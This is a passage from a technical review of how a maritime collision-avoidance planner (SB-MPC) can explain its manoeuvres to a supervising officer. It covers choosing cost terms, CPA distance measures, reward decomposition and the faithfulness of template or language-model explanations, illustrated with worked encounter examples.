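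| | Ship A | Ship B | Cost (larger value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | Collision 4 + rule 3 = 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Turn to starboard | Rule 3 | Collision 4.5 | 4.5 |

The planner prefers the turn by 2.5 points. There are two obvious ways to divide that gap into terms, and both fail.

One option is to record each plan's largest collision cost and largest rule penalty separately. Holding course then has a collision cost of 4 and a rule penalty of 3, while the turn has 4.5 and 3. The turn has a higher collision cost and the same rule penalty, so the differences sum to −0.5 instead of 2.5. The course penalties also count against the turn. F_exp is therefore empty, and there is nothing to display even though the planner clearly prefers the turn.

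The other option is to split each plan's largest value into its two parts. Holding course has 4 for collision and 3 for the rule, and the turn has 4.5 and 0. The turn therefore saves 3 on the rule and adds 0.5 for collision. These differences do sum to the overall saving of 2.5, and the procedure selects rule compliance as the larger saving. But the turn breaches the same rule towards the same ship, so the supervisor would be given a false reason.

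The planner actually prefers the turn because, after it, the dangerous pass and the rule breach no longer involve the same ship. That reason comes from the formula, and a seafarer might not consider it a reason at all.

Jose and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the planner adds its terms, but that makes it a different planner from the published SB-MPC. In this encounter, the additive planner would hold course, because its total would be 7 for holding course and at least 7.5 for turning. A designer who wants to explain the published SB-MPC one term at a time must either change how the ship behaves or find a way to explain a maximum.

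The problem matters in practice because Johansen and colleagues designed the planner for traffic of this kind. In one of their simulations, six ships cross from starboard, and the planner's ship turns to port, passing ahead of five and behind the sixth. Even a correct statement that the turn reduces collision risk would need to identify which ship the risk involves.

### Enough reasons to justify the choice

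Another way to select terms is to ask how many advantages it takes to outweigh all the disadvantages. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed this approach for software that learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such software estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward it expects if it takes that action now and follows its usual policy afterwards. Later rewards count for slightly less. A single Q-value is as uninformative as a single total cost, so they divide the reward into meaningful types and learn a separate Q-value for each type c:

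Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. To explain why the software prefers action a₁ to a₂, they subtract type by type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

They call the full list of differences a reward difference explanation and draw it as a bar chart. With many types the chart can be overwhelming, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. It takes four steps:

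1. Add up the sizes of all the disadvantages of a₁. Call the sum d.
2. Find the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. Taking the largest advantages first will find it.
3. Add up that set without its smallest member. Call the result v. It is the advantage that would remain if one reason were missing, and it is too small to outweigh d.
4. Find the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum is greater than v. They show why every advantage in the first set is necessary.

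For the ship that stops between the shoals, the disadvantages total d = 4.0 + 3.5 = 7.5. Collision risk alone saves only 5.0, so the explanation also needs the rule penalty, which brings the savings to 8.0. Without the rule penalty, v is 5.0. Neither disadvantage alone exceeds that, so the explanation includes both. The supervisor would see all four terms, which is no shorter than the full list but shows that the decision was close. The example also reveals a weakness in the rule used by Jose and colleagues, because the one term it would select doesn't justify the choice.

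The result is shorter in the worked encounter, where collision risk alone is a sufficient reason against holding course. The only disadvantage listed is the 0.09 for leaving the course. A supervisor hardly needs to know about it, but it is included because v is zero and any disadvantage exceeds that.

When an action has no disadvantages, Juozapaitis and colleagues leave both sets empty and conclude that the action is better in all respects. In the worked encounter, the starboard turn has no disadvantage against either port turn. Telling an officer that it is "no worse on any count" would arguably be more useful than citing the 0.71 points for leaving the course.

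They compare their method with an earlier one by Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), which leaves out the disadvantages and assumes that every reason not shown has its worst possible value. That test is stricter, so an explanation needs more reasons to pass it.

### Whether the parts describe the same plan

Reward decomposition works only if the separate Q-values describe what the software will do. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an existing learning method, HRA, does not meet this condition because it trains each component as if that component alone would choose all later actions.

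In a test on a small grid containing cliffs, a monster, gold and treasure, the HRA software kept steering into a wall from the cell directly below the treasure instead of moving up. The separate Q-values showed why. Reaching the treasure would end the episode, whereas any other move seemed to leave time for both the treasure and some extra gold. The gold component's value included a later trip to the gold, and the treasure component's value included a later trip to the treasure, so their sum counted both.

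Their own method, drQ, first finds the action with the highest combined value and then updates every component assuming the software will take that action. They proved that a version that stores its values in a table converges to the best policy and to the correct values for each component. SB-MPC avoids this difficulty with its components because it computes all the cost terms from the same simulated path, but it has a difficulty later, when it combines them.

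The method also helped find faults in the reward itself. In a simulated moon landing, the reward included a landing bonus, penalties for crashing and for using fuel, and shaping rewards, which are added to guide learning. Near the landing pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal explanations mainly cited the shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the pad. An engineer could use the table of alternatives for the worked encounter in the same way, even though its explanations would be of little use to an officer.

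### Earlier rules from decision analysis

The problem of choosing which term to explain arose decades earlier in decision analysis, the formal study of choices with several objectives. *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1988) deals with advice to physicians. Computers struggled to explain such advice without mathematical arguments, although human analysts could do it well.

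Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, proposed a program to explain choices made with an additive value model. The model has the same form as an additive cost function, except that higher totals are better. In one example, a computer operator's print queue is nearly full. The operator could delete a huge file and anger its owner, print it on expensive paper, or copy it to tape, which takes more work. Klein wanted users to be able to correct the model when an explanation failed to convince them.

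Carenini and Moore, in *A Strategy for Generating Evaluative Arguments*, adopt a measure from Klein's later work called compellingness:

compellingness = weight × (value of option 1 − value of option 2)

Compellingness is the same kind of quantity as the difference Jose and colleagues calculate for each cost term, but the selection rule is different. An objective is worth mentioning if the size of its compellingness exceeds the average for comparable objectives by more than k standard deviations. The designer sets k, and a higher value gives a shorter argument.

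For the ship that stops, the four sizes are 5.0, 3.0, 4.0 and 3.5, with an average of about 3.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.7. If k is 1, the threshold is about 4.6 and only collision risk passes, as in the procedure of Jose and colleagues. If k is 0, the threshold falls to the average, and the 4.0 points against stopping also pass. The rule therefore treats gains and losses alike and can leave out trivial ones, such as the 0.09 in the worked encounter. Unlike a minimal sufficient explanation, it does not guarantee that the reasons shown are enough to justify the choice.

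Carenini and Moore also follow argumentation theory's advice on opposing evidence. A writer can omit weak counterarguments but should briefly acknowledge strong ones, partly to seem reasonable. On a ship, a better reason to acknowledge strong ones is that the supervisor is deciding whether to overrule the planner.

The weights in Klein's system, which advises house buyers, are meant to represent the user's own preferences, and the user can change them. Someone who cares more about a nearby park than about the neighbourhood gets an argument in which the park counts for more. SB-MPC's weights come from its designers, and a ship's supervisor cannot change them. A supervisor who cares more about the traffic rules than the designers did may see only CPA distances in the explanations, because the rule penalty keeps ranking second.

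## How each cost term is given a measure

Once the procedure has selected a term, the display needs something to show for it. Jose and colleagues use a lookup table that pairs cost terms with cost measures. A measure should mean something to a seafarer and should also correlate directly with the way the planner computes the cost. The table contains five:

| Cost term | What it penalizes | Cost measure |
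|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | Passing another ship close by, soon and at high relative speed | CPA distance to that ship |
| Rule compliance | Breaching Rule 14 or 15 | COLREGs rule number |
| Transitional cost | Breaking off a manoeuvre that follows the rules | Transition behaviour |
| Leaving the speed | Differing from the autopilot's speed | Speed offset |
| Leaving the course | Differing from the autopilot's course | Course offset |

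SB-MPC has seven cost terms, and the two for changing the previous command have no measure of their own. This matters little because the explanations appear when the planner first adds an offset. At that point, the previous command is to follow the route at normal speed, so the change of command equals the offset, and one measure can serve for both.

The procedure can select a change-of-command term even at that moment. Suppose the planner turns 30 degrees to starboard, the foil is a 45-degree turn to port, and both pass well clear without breaching a rule. With Hagen's weights, the starboard turn saves 0.45 on the term for leaving the course and 0.49 on the term for changing the command, because a change to port has the higher weight. The display could still show the two course offsets, 30 and 45 degrees. Later in the encounter, the change-of-command term would need its own measure, since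 a ship that goes from an offset of 30 degrees to 45 has changed its command by only 15.

The transitional cost has the opposite problem: it has a measure, but the display never uses it. Kufoalor, Wilthil and colleagues, in *Autonomous COLREGs-Compliant Decision Making using Maritime Radar Tracking and Model Predictive Control*, describe this cost as a penalty for ending a COLREGs-compliant manoeuvre, which prevents unnecessary switching. At the first offset, there is no manoeuvre to end yet. The measure would matter in a system that explained every update. For example, when Hagen's simulated boat switched from passing a slower vessel on one side to passing it on the other, a supervisor would have wanted to know why.

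### Two kinds of CPA distance

The CPA distance on a radar display normally assumes that both vessels keep their present course and speed. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) uses this definition. If p and v are the own ship's position and velocity, and p_o and v_o are the other ship's, then:

time to CPA = −(p − p_o) · (v − v_o) / |v − v_o|²

CPA distance = |(p + time to CPA × v) − (p_o + time to CPA × v_o)|

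Jose and colleagues instead measure the distance along the planner's predicted paths, which may bend. In the worked encounter, a ship that turns 15 degrees to starboard and holds its new course passes the other ship at 98 metres. If it held that course for only 40 seconds and then steered 15 degrees to port of its original course to get back to its route, it would pass at 44 metres. Just after the first turn, a radar would show 98 metres for this plan and the explanation would show 44. The 44-metre figure is the right one for judging the plan, but an officer who saw both might well conclude that the software had made a mistake.

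### From recorded value to sentence

The planner records the measures for every candidate while it computes the costs, because it could not work them out from the costs afterwards. Any pass outside the safety distance has a collision cost of zero, so passes at 98 and 211 metres look the same. The rule penalty is the same for either rule, so the planner has to store the rule number when it runs the tests. The measures take little memory, since five measures for 52 candidates is 260 values for each of the other ships.

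In the worked encounter, the planner turns 15 degrees to starboard, and the supervisor sees that turn compared with the nominal route and with the lowest-cost turn to port. These are the relevant records:

| Candidate | CPA distance | Rule breached | Speed offset | Course offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° to starboard (fact) | 98 m | None | None | 15° to starboard |
| Hold course and speed (nominal route) | 20 m | None | None | None |
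| 45° to port (alternative) | 211 m | None | None | 45° to port |

Against the nominal route, the procedure selects collision risk. The program looks up that term in the mapping, finds CPA distance, and reads 98 and 20 metres from the records. It then puts the two values into a text template, which is a fixed sentence with gaps. With an invented wording for the template, the result would be:

> Turning 15° to starboard passes the other ship at 98 metres, compared with 20 metres on the original route.

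Against the port turn, the procedure selects the term for leaving the course, and the mapping gives the course offset:

> Turning to starboard takes a course change of 15°, compared with 45° for the best turn to port.

An officer could check the first sentence against the chart and the radar. The second is accurate but leaves out the obvious answer, Rule 14.

### Showing the explanation before the turn

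A supervisor needs time to read an explanation before the ship manoeuvres. Jose and colleagues therefore run the planner on a simulated future. The program takes the current best manoeuvre, simulates all the ships for five seconds, and runs SB-MPC again from their new positions. It repeats this until the planner adds an offset or the simulation reaches a time limit, beyond which the predictions become less reliable. If the first offset appears after six steps, the supervisor gets the explanation 30 seconds before the turn.

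The extra computing is modest. Looking two minutes ahead takes 24 more runs, or about 750,000 position comparisons for each of the other ships with Hagen's settings. But the method can't give notice of a vessel that the sensors detect only when the planner already needs to turn, and a supervisor would badly want more time in such a sudden encounter.

The numbers in the sentence also depend on the prediction. Kufoalor and colleagues point out that at long range a small error in a vessel's estimated course can become a large error in its predicted position. Johansen and colleagues suggest testing the planner with errors of 3 degrees. In the worked encounter, an error of that size in the other ship's course would change the CPA distance on the original route from 20 metres to about 4 or 36, depending on its direction, so the phrase "compared with 20 metres" implies too much certainty.

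This problem could not appear in the trial, because the simulated vessels travelled in straight lines and the planner had their exact positions. On a real ship, the program would have to update the sentence as new measurements arrived, and the selected term might change while the officer was reading.

The screen has a map on the left and three panels on the right. On the map, the proposed path is white, the alternative is orange and the nominal route is faint red. Dots along the proposed and alternative paths are farther apart where the ship would travel faster. The top panel gives the course and speed for each of the three paths at the coming decision point. The explanations appear below it in tinted boxes, each under the action it concerns. The bottom panel lists the other vessels.

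This layout partly makes up for the one-sided sentences. The box for the nominal route lists only the 78-metre gain, but the panel above it shows that the gain requires a 15-degree turn. An officer can weigh the gain against the turn without seeing a cost value.

### What a good measure needs

Decision analysts face the same choice when they measure an objective, and they call the chosen measure an attribute. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) distinguishes natural, constructed and proxy attributes. A natural attribute is a scale that people already use and understand in the same way, such as cost in dollars. Analysts invent a constructed attribute when no such scale exists, for example a five-point scale of public support for a project. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) describes a proxy attribute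 as an indirect measure of an ultimate objective. An ambulance service that wants to save lives might use its response time as a proxy.

Keeney and Gregory list five properties that an attribute should have:

- Unambiguous: each value corresponds clearly to a consequence.
- Comprehensive: the scale covers the full range of consequences that matter for the objective.
- Direct: the scale describes the consequence itself.
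- Operational: people can get the values in practice and use them to weigh one objective against another.
- Understandable: the people involved can grasp the values and communicate them.

The ship measures fit this scheme fairly well, although several of them combine a natural scale with an indirect use:

| Measure | Ultimate objective | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPA distance | Avoid a collision | Proxy on a natural scale | Not direct |
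| Rule number | Follow the COLREGs | Constructed | Not comprehensive |
| Transition behaviour | Be predictable to other ships | Constructed | Ambiguous until designers define its values |
| Speed offset | Keep to the schedule | Proxy on a natural scale | Not direct |
| Course offset | Avoid a detour | Proxy on a natural scale | Not direct |

CPA distance is the strongest of the five. It is a natural attribute if the objective is to pass at a safe distance, as Rule 8 requires, but a proxy if the objective is to avoid a collision, since 100 metres may be ample for an 8-metre boat and alarmingly close for a tanker. It is also slightly ambiguous unless the designers specify which points they measure between. In their sea trials, Kufoalor and colleagues used the *Telemetron*, which is 3 metres wide, and a tug 6 metres wide. If the two passed on parallel courses with 20 metres between their centre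 lines, their hulls would be 15.5 metres apart.

A rule number works differently because it is only a name. Breaching Rule 15 is not worse than breaching Rule 14, and a template can't subtract one number from the other. The planner measures whether a candidate breaches a rule, and the number identifies that rule for the supervisor. SB-MPC tests for two rules, so most of the COLREGs cannot appear in this part of the display.

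The offsets are easy to obtain and understand, but they don't measure the time and distance that worry an officer about a detour. A 15-degree turn held for one minute adds much less of both than the same turn held for ten.

Keeney and Gregory's properties concern how a measure relates to an objective. A cost measure also has to match the cost's formula, and the two requirements can conflict. The course offset is the quantity SB-MPC uses in its course penalty, but it is a rather poor guide to the length of a detour. CPA distance is closer to what officers care about, but it is only one of the quantities in the collision cost.

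### When the sentence is faithful

The procedure chooses a term by its cost, but the display reports it by its measure. This is the central compromise in the method. The sentence can be a faithful account of the planner's choice only if cost and measure move together. For a term f with measure m, the minimum condition is:

whenever f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′), m(S, τ*) must be better than m(S, τ′)

"Better" means a larger CPA distance, a smaller offset, or no rule breach where the foil has one.

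The direct correlation that Jose and colleagues ask for is weaker than this. Every explanation concerns one pair of candidates, and two quantities can correlate strongly across all 52 candidates but still rank one pair in opposite orders.

With Hagen's weights, the speed and course offsets meet the condition because each penalty rises whenever its offset does. The rule measure also meets it when there is only one other ship, because the fact can then have the lower rule cost only if the foil breaches a rule and the fact does not.

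Collision risk is less reliable. In the worked encounter, the slow-ahead candidate's collision cost fell while its CPA distance stayed the same. Kufoalor and colleagues' planner also keeps reducing a vessel's collision cost after the radar loses track of it, although the predicted distance may stay the same.

A definition in *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) helps describe the gap by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually were. A sentence about CPA distance implies one influence on the collision cost, but the formula contains at least three. The sentence is still true in the comparison with the nominal route, where distance was decisive because the turn took the ship outside the safety distance and reduced the cost to zero. When both plans pass inside the safety distance, time or speed may account for most of the difference in cost.

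Whether a measure is faithful also depends on the planner, so designers can't copy the mapping from one ship system to another. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) describes a planner that adds a constant penalty when vessels collide. Its collision term is the same for a pass at 5 metres as for one at 500, provided neither counts as a collision. "Passes 78 metres farther away" would therefore never describe that term accurately, and it would be better to say that one path leads to a collision and the other doesn't. The planner in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance* uses measures closer to the officer's own terms. It treats an encounter as a risk when the CPA distance is below a set limit and the time to CPA is within a set range, so a sentence giving both values would report that test exactly.

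Another option is to avoid the problem by showing the risk value itself. According to Osaka Metropolitan University, Yoshioka and Hashimoto did this in a 2025 paper, in which their ship-navigation AI explains its decisions and intentions with numerical values for collision risk. Showing the value directly loses no information, but unless the numbers have a fixed meaning that officers can learn, it brings back the difficulty that cost measures were meant to solve.

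The SB-MPC program already has the costs and measures for every candidate, so with little extra computation it can check whether the measure favours the fact before it displays anything. If not, the program can use the term with the next-largest saving, or show time and relative speed as well. Jose and colleagues describe no such check. The check would catch ties and reversals, but not the case where the ship passes one metre farther away and a lower relative speed accounts for nearly all of the saving.

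Careful wording helps a little. "Turns because it passes farther away" is a claim about the cost function, while "Passes at 98 metres, compared with 20" is a prediction about two paths and can be true whatever the planner's reasons were. But a supervisor who reads the second sentence in a box of explanations will still take it as the reason for the turn.

### Templates and language models

Templates cover only the questions their designers expected. Jose and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use conversational AI to ask about other manoeuvres in more depth. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues built such a system for automated planning more generally (*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 2026). Several language-model agents handle the conversation, and designers can combine them with different methods of computing explanations. Their user study compares a template-based interface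 with a version of the system that explains conflicts between goals.

On a ship, a language model would most obviously help in choosing the foil. An officer could ask "why not slow down and let him pass ahead?", and the model could translate the question into conditions on both speed and course, a combination that the fixed list of characteristics doesn't include.

The main worry about using language models to explain decisions is that they may give reasons that did not produce the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that when a model explains its own answer, the explanation comes from the same process as the answer, without any special access to how that process worked. It concludes that faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the writing of the explanation. A ship planner already separates the two, because SB-MPC chooses the turn, the selection procedure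 finds the cost term, and the language model would only put the result into words.

An addition could still be coherent but misleading. Matton used a second language model to change one concept at a time in a question, then estimated how much each concept affected the answer. In a medical test, some explanations misrepresented which evidence had influenced the model's decision, and in a test of social bias, some hid the influence of bias. Those models were explaining their own answers, which is harder than copying two distances from a record, so the results give little indication of how often a model would misreport 98 metres. Current models would probably do so very rarely.

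Language models seem more likely to add a good reason that the planner never considered. A model might write that an early turn to starboard also makes the ship's intentions clear to the other vessel. That is sound seamanship, but SB-MPC's cost function doesn't reward it. An officer would find the sentence convincing and think too highly of the planner. A program can easily check the numbers in a generated sentence against the records, but detecting an added reason is much harder.

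Templates are easier to approve in advance. Five measures and two foils need only ten sentences, with gaps for the values, and a group of officers could read them all in an afternoon. Templates also always produce the same words from the same records. *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that a language model's output can vary between runs and that removing a comma from the input can change it.

The safest combination is probably a language model to interpret the officer's question and a template to write the answer. If the model misinterpreted the question, the answer would still name the manoeuvre that was compared, so the officer could see that it was the wrong one. Neither a language model nor a template can make up for a poor measure. If the program supplies only the CPA distances, a language model will word the same incomplete reason more fluently. Adding the time and relative speed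 would allow a fuller reason, but the officer would have more to read before the turn.

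## When distance and collision cost disagree

Many explanations will rely on a CPA distance, because collision risk is one of only two terms that can favour a first turn over the nominal route. A designer can use the weights Hagen used to work out when that distance is enough and when it misleads. The encounters below are invented unless a source is named, and the ships in them keep a constant course and speed.

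### Deriving the distance

Let r be the other ship's position as seen from one's own ship, and w its velocity as seen from one's own ship. After t seconds, the square of the distance between them is:

|r + t × w|² = |r|² + 2t (r · w) + t² |w|²

This is a parabola in t. Its slope is 2(r · w) + 2t |w|², and setting the slope to zero gives the formula already quoted for radar displays, in shorter notation:

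time to CPA = −(r · w) / |w|²

The CPA distance is the length of r + t × w at that time.

In the worked encounter, r = (−20, 600) in metres east and north, and w = (0, −10) in metres per second. Then r · w = −6,000 and |w|² = 100, so the CPA is 60 seconds away. By then the other ship is at (−20, 0), 20 metres to port. After a 15-degree turn to starboard, w is about (−1.29, −9.83), and the same steps give a CPA distance of 98 metres after 59.7 seconds. Both distances match the earlier table.

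A rearrangement by Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*, gives the distance at any other time:

distance² = |w|² × (t − time to CPA)² + (CPA distance)²

On the nominal route, for example, the ships would be within 40 metres of each other for about 7 seconds. If they approached at 1 metre per second instead of 10, the same 20-metre pass would keep them that close for over a minute.

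A display should also ignore the CPA distance once the time to CPA is negative. If two ships passed 20 metres apart a minute ago and are now 600 metres apart, the formula still gives 20 metres, with a time of −60 seconds.

### Why officers use it, and what it leaves out

Officers have good reasons to trust this number. It depends on two positions and two velocities, with no weights for an engineer to retune, and officers can compare it with the radar. It also bears directly on Rule 8. Participants in the trial by Jose and colleagues used CPA distance and time to CPA to describe the different foils they asked for.

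But the distance doesn't show on which side the other ship passes. Dietrich and colleagues define a signed version that does, with a minus sign meaning that the other ship passes to port. In the worked encounter, it is −20 metres for holding course, −98 metres for the starboard turn and +58 metres for the 15-degree port turn. A template could write "98 metres to port" with no extra work.

The distance also doesn't show whether a ship passes ahead or astern. Stankiewicz, Heistand and Kobilarov, in *Quantifying Good Seamanship For Autonomous Surface Vessel Performance Evaluation*, point out that passing close behind a ship is much less risky than passing equally close ahead. They measure risk with a ship domain, an area around a vessel that other vessels should stay out of. For a ship travelling at 20 knots, their formulas give a domain of about 13 ship lengths ahead, 9 to starboard, 8 astern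 and 7 to port. They add that when one ship crosses another's bow, the highest risk probably comes well before the CPA.

SB-MPC's collision term has the same limitation, because its safety distance is the same in every direction. An explanation based on CPA distance can therefore be faithful to the planner even when an officer would rightly object to the plan.

Leaving out the time to CPA causes more trouble. In an example from *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025), the software flags a vessel because its CPA distance of 226 metres is below the threshold, even though the CPA is 101.6 minutes away. If those ships approached each other at 10 metres per second, a one-degree error in the direction of their relative motion would move the CPA by about a kilometre. The planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention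 for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) avoids such alarms by reacting only when both the distance and the time are below their thresholds.

### Time and relative speed

For a pass inside the safety distance of 40 metres, Hagen's weights give a collision cost of about:

0.5 × (relative speed)² × (40 / CPA distance)⁴ / time to CPA

| Relative speed | Time to CPA | CPA distance | Collision cost |
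|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 120 s | 20 m | 6.7 |
| 10 m/s | 60 s | 22 m | 9.1 |
| 10 m/s | 60 s | 20 m | 13.3 |
| 5 m/s | 60 s | 20 m | 3.3 |
| 10 m/s | 60 s | 41 m | 0 |
| 10 m/s | 60 s | 400 m | 0 |

The first two rows are a reversal: the wider pass has the higher cost because it comes sooner. If the planner proposed the first and the nominal route led to the second, the template would produce this:

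> Passes the other ship at 20 metres, compared with 22 metres on the original route.

The sentence offers a disadvantage as the reason for the manoeuvre, and an officer would probably conclude that the software was broken. Adding the times repairs it:

> Passes the other ship at 20 metres in 120 seconds, compared with 22 metres in 60 seconds on the original route.

Distance counts for much more than time in the formula, so this reversal happens only when the two distances are fairly similar. Passing 19 per cent farther away cancels out a halving of the time to CPA. Relative speed has a larger effect than time does, and it takes 41 per cent more distance to cancel out a doubling of speed.

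The third and fourth rows differ only in relative speed. A template would produce "Passes at 20 metres, compared with 20 metres", which gives no reason. Naming the quantity that changed fixes this: "Passes at the same distance, but at half the relative speed." In the extreme case, a ship running alongside at 10 metres on the same course and at the same speed has a collision cost of zero, because the relative speed is zero.

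All three quantities can change at once. Suppose the other ship in the worked encounter is steering 0.6 degrees towards one's own track, and shoals on both sides rule out a turn. If one's own ship holds its speed, the two pass at 17 metres after 60 seconds, with a collision cost of 25.5. If one's own ship stops, the other has twice as long to drift closer, and they pass at 14 metres after 120 seconds, with a collision cost of only 6.9. Penalties for stopping raise the total to 14.4, the lowest of the remaining candidates, so the planner stops the ship. The template would explain this as "Passes at 14 metres, compared with 17 metres."

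Because the formula multiplies its parts, a program can work out how much each part contributed to the change:

- Relative speed fell from 10 to 5 metres per second, which divides the cost by 4.
- The time to CPA rose from 60 to 120 seconds, which divides it by 2.
- The CPA distance fell from 17 to 14 metres, which multiplies it by about 2.2.

Together these divide the cost by about 3.7. Relative speed did the most, so it belongs in the sentence:

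> Stopping halves the relative speed, from 10 to 5 metres per second, but passes 3 metres closer, at 14 metres.

The same calculation also covers the case that a simple direction check misses, where the pass is slightly wider but collision cost falls mostly because the speed is lower.

A more cautious program could withhold the sentence whenever the distance and the collision cost disagree. That is better than displaying a false reason, and it may be the only option if a longer sentence doesn't fit. But it would also hide that the manoeuvre brings the ships closer together, which a supervisor would want to know before approving it.

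### Beyond the safety distance

The last two rows of the table have the same cost even though one pass is nearly ten times as wide as the other. A display that always listed the CPA distance could present "Passes at 400 metres, compared with 41 metres" as a reason, even though the collision term is the same for both plans. The selection procedure used by Jose and colleagues avoids this mistake when there is only one other ship, because it never selects a term on which fact and foil are equal.

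A weaker version of the problem does get through. The sentence for the worked encounter, 98 metres compared with 20, suggests that the planner gave credit for all 78 extra metres. In fact only the first 20 of them affected the cost, and a pass at 41 metres would have scored just as well. The ship passes at 98 metres because the smallest turn on the planner's list is 15 degrees. Showing the safety distance makes this clear:

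> Passes at 98 metres, outside the 40-metre safety distance. The original route passes at 20 metres.

This version is also easier for the supervisor to dispute, because an officer can judge whether 40 metres is enough room for this ship in this weather, whereas it is hard to judge whether a collision weight of 0.5 is right.

Near the boundary, small differences in distance change the collision cost a lot. For a pass 60 seconds away at 10 metres per second, increasing the distance from 39 to 41 metres lowers the collision cost by 0.92, about six times the cost of a 15-degree turn to starboard. Increasing it further, to 400 metres, does not lower the collision cost.

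The safety distance matters even more if supervisors can choose foils by CPA distance, as the participants wanted. When an officer asks "why not give him more room?", the foil and the proposed path both have a collision cost of zero. The procedure would then use another term, and the explanation would be that the proposed turn takes a smaller change of course. A better answer would be "Both paths stay outside the 40-metre safety distance, and the proposed one needs a smaller turn," because it would show the officer that room beyond the safety distance doesn't count in the planner's choice.

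### Which ship the distance refers to

With several ships, the one that passes closest may not be the one that determines the collision cost. In this example, one's own ship is overtaking Ship A, a slow vessel, at a relative speed of 2 metres per second, with the CPA 100 seconds away. Ship B is approaching at 10 metres per second, with the CPA 40 seconds away. For simplicity, the times and relative speeds are the same under both plans.

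| | Ship A | Ship B | Larger cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 15 m (cost 1.0) | 30 m (cost 4.0) | 4.0, from Ship B |
| Proposed turn | 14 m (cost 1.3) | 60 m (cost 0) | 1.3, from Ship A |

The turn is better because it takes the ship clear of Ship B. If the program reports the smallest CPA distance in each plan, the supervisor reads "Passes at 14 metres, compared with 15 metres." If it reports the distance to whichever ship sets the cost, the supervisor reads "Passes at 14 metres, compared with 30 metres," which is worse because it compares distances to two different ships.

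The program should instead find the ship whose cost fell most and report the distance to that ship in both plans:

> The new route passes Ship B at 60 metres, up from 30 metres on the original route. The closest ship on the new route is Ship A, at 14 metres.

Without the second sentence, the officer might approve the turn without noticing Ship A.

Naming one ship is less satisfactory when a planner combines the risks from all of them. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) multiplies the chances of avoiding each obstacle to get the chance of avoiding them all. If the collision probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the chance of avoiding both is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the combined risk is 0.44. Stankiewicz and colleagues combine their risk scores for different ships in the same way. With this formula, a manoeuvre can be better because it slightly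 reduces the risk from each of five ships. No single distance would explain that choice, so the display would have to list several ships or describe the total reduction in risk.

### Planners with named zones

Another way to reduce these disagreements is to build the cost function around distances that people can name. The planner described by Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues (2019), in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, surrounds each moving vessel with three nested zones. In a later paper on the same planner, Eriksen and Breivik (2019), in *Short-term ASV Collision Avoidance with Static and Moving Obstacles*, explain the zones in plain words:

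| Zone | Ahead | To starboard | To port or astern | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 250 m | 225 m | 125 m | Entering is allowable |
| Safety | 150 m | 175 m | 75 m | Entering is undesirable |
| Collision | 50 m | 125 m | 25 m | The ship should not enter |

The penalty rises from zero at the outer edge of the margin zone to 0.1 at the edge of the safety zone and 1 at the edge of the collision zone. Inside the collision zone it can rise to 2. The size of each zone depends on the direction from the other vessel, so the same distance can have very different penalties. At 100 metres, the penalty is 0.05 to port or astern, 0.55 directly ahead and 1.25 to starboard.

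The name of a zone is a fairly good cost measure for this planner, but CPA distance alone would be a poor one. In two sea trials with a vessel crossing from starboard, the planner's boat passed 214 metres ahead of the vessel in one and 106 metres astern of it in the other. Eriksen and colleagues describe both passes as only slightly inside the margin zone. If the boat was directly ahead and directly astern at closest approach, the penalties were almost equal, at 0.036 and 0.038. "Stays in the margin zone" describes both passes accurately, but judged by distance alone, the first would seem twice as safe.

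The zones extend farther to starboard to encourage manoeuvres that follow the COLREGs, so when an explanation mentions entering the collision zone, the actual problem may be passing on the wrong side. To explain safety and rule compliance separately, a designer would have to split the penalty into two terms.

The planner also sums the penalty over time and over all vessels. Thirty seconds in the margin zone at a penalty of 0.09 per second adds up to 2.7, while four seconds in the safety zone at 0.5 per second adds up to 2.0. The planner would choose the second, but an explanation that named only the zones would wrongly suggest that the first was better. Stating how long the ship spends in each zone fixes this.

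Eriksen and colleagues made the penalty continuous across zone boundaries so that small errors in a vessel's estimated position would have little effect on the planner. The zone names still change abruptly, so a ship that moves from 126 to 124 metres astern enters the margin zone even though its penalty rises by only 0.002. In SB-MPC, by contrast, the cost itself jumps at the safety distance.

### When the prediction is uncertain

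All these repairs depend on the predicted distance being accurate. The 3-degree course error considered earlier moves the CPA distance on the nominal route to about 4 or 36 metres. Because the formula uses a fourth power, the collision cost then ranges from about 1.3 to more than 6,000. Errors that an officer would consider ordinary can therefore change the cost enormously between updates.

Radar errors can be much larger. In one of the sea trials by Eriksen and colleagues, the estimated course of the other vessel often fluctuated by more than 20 degrees, and in another by up to 40. The predicted distances varied a good deal, but the planner kept to a fairly smooth manoeuvre because changing it carried a penalty. In the worked encounter, an error of 20 degrees would change "20 metres to port" to either 124 metres to port or 85 metres to starboard. An explanation revised with every update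 would therefore keep changing while the ship continued the same manoeuvre.

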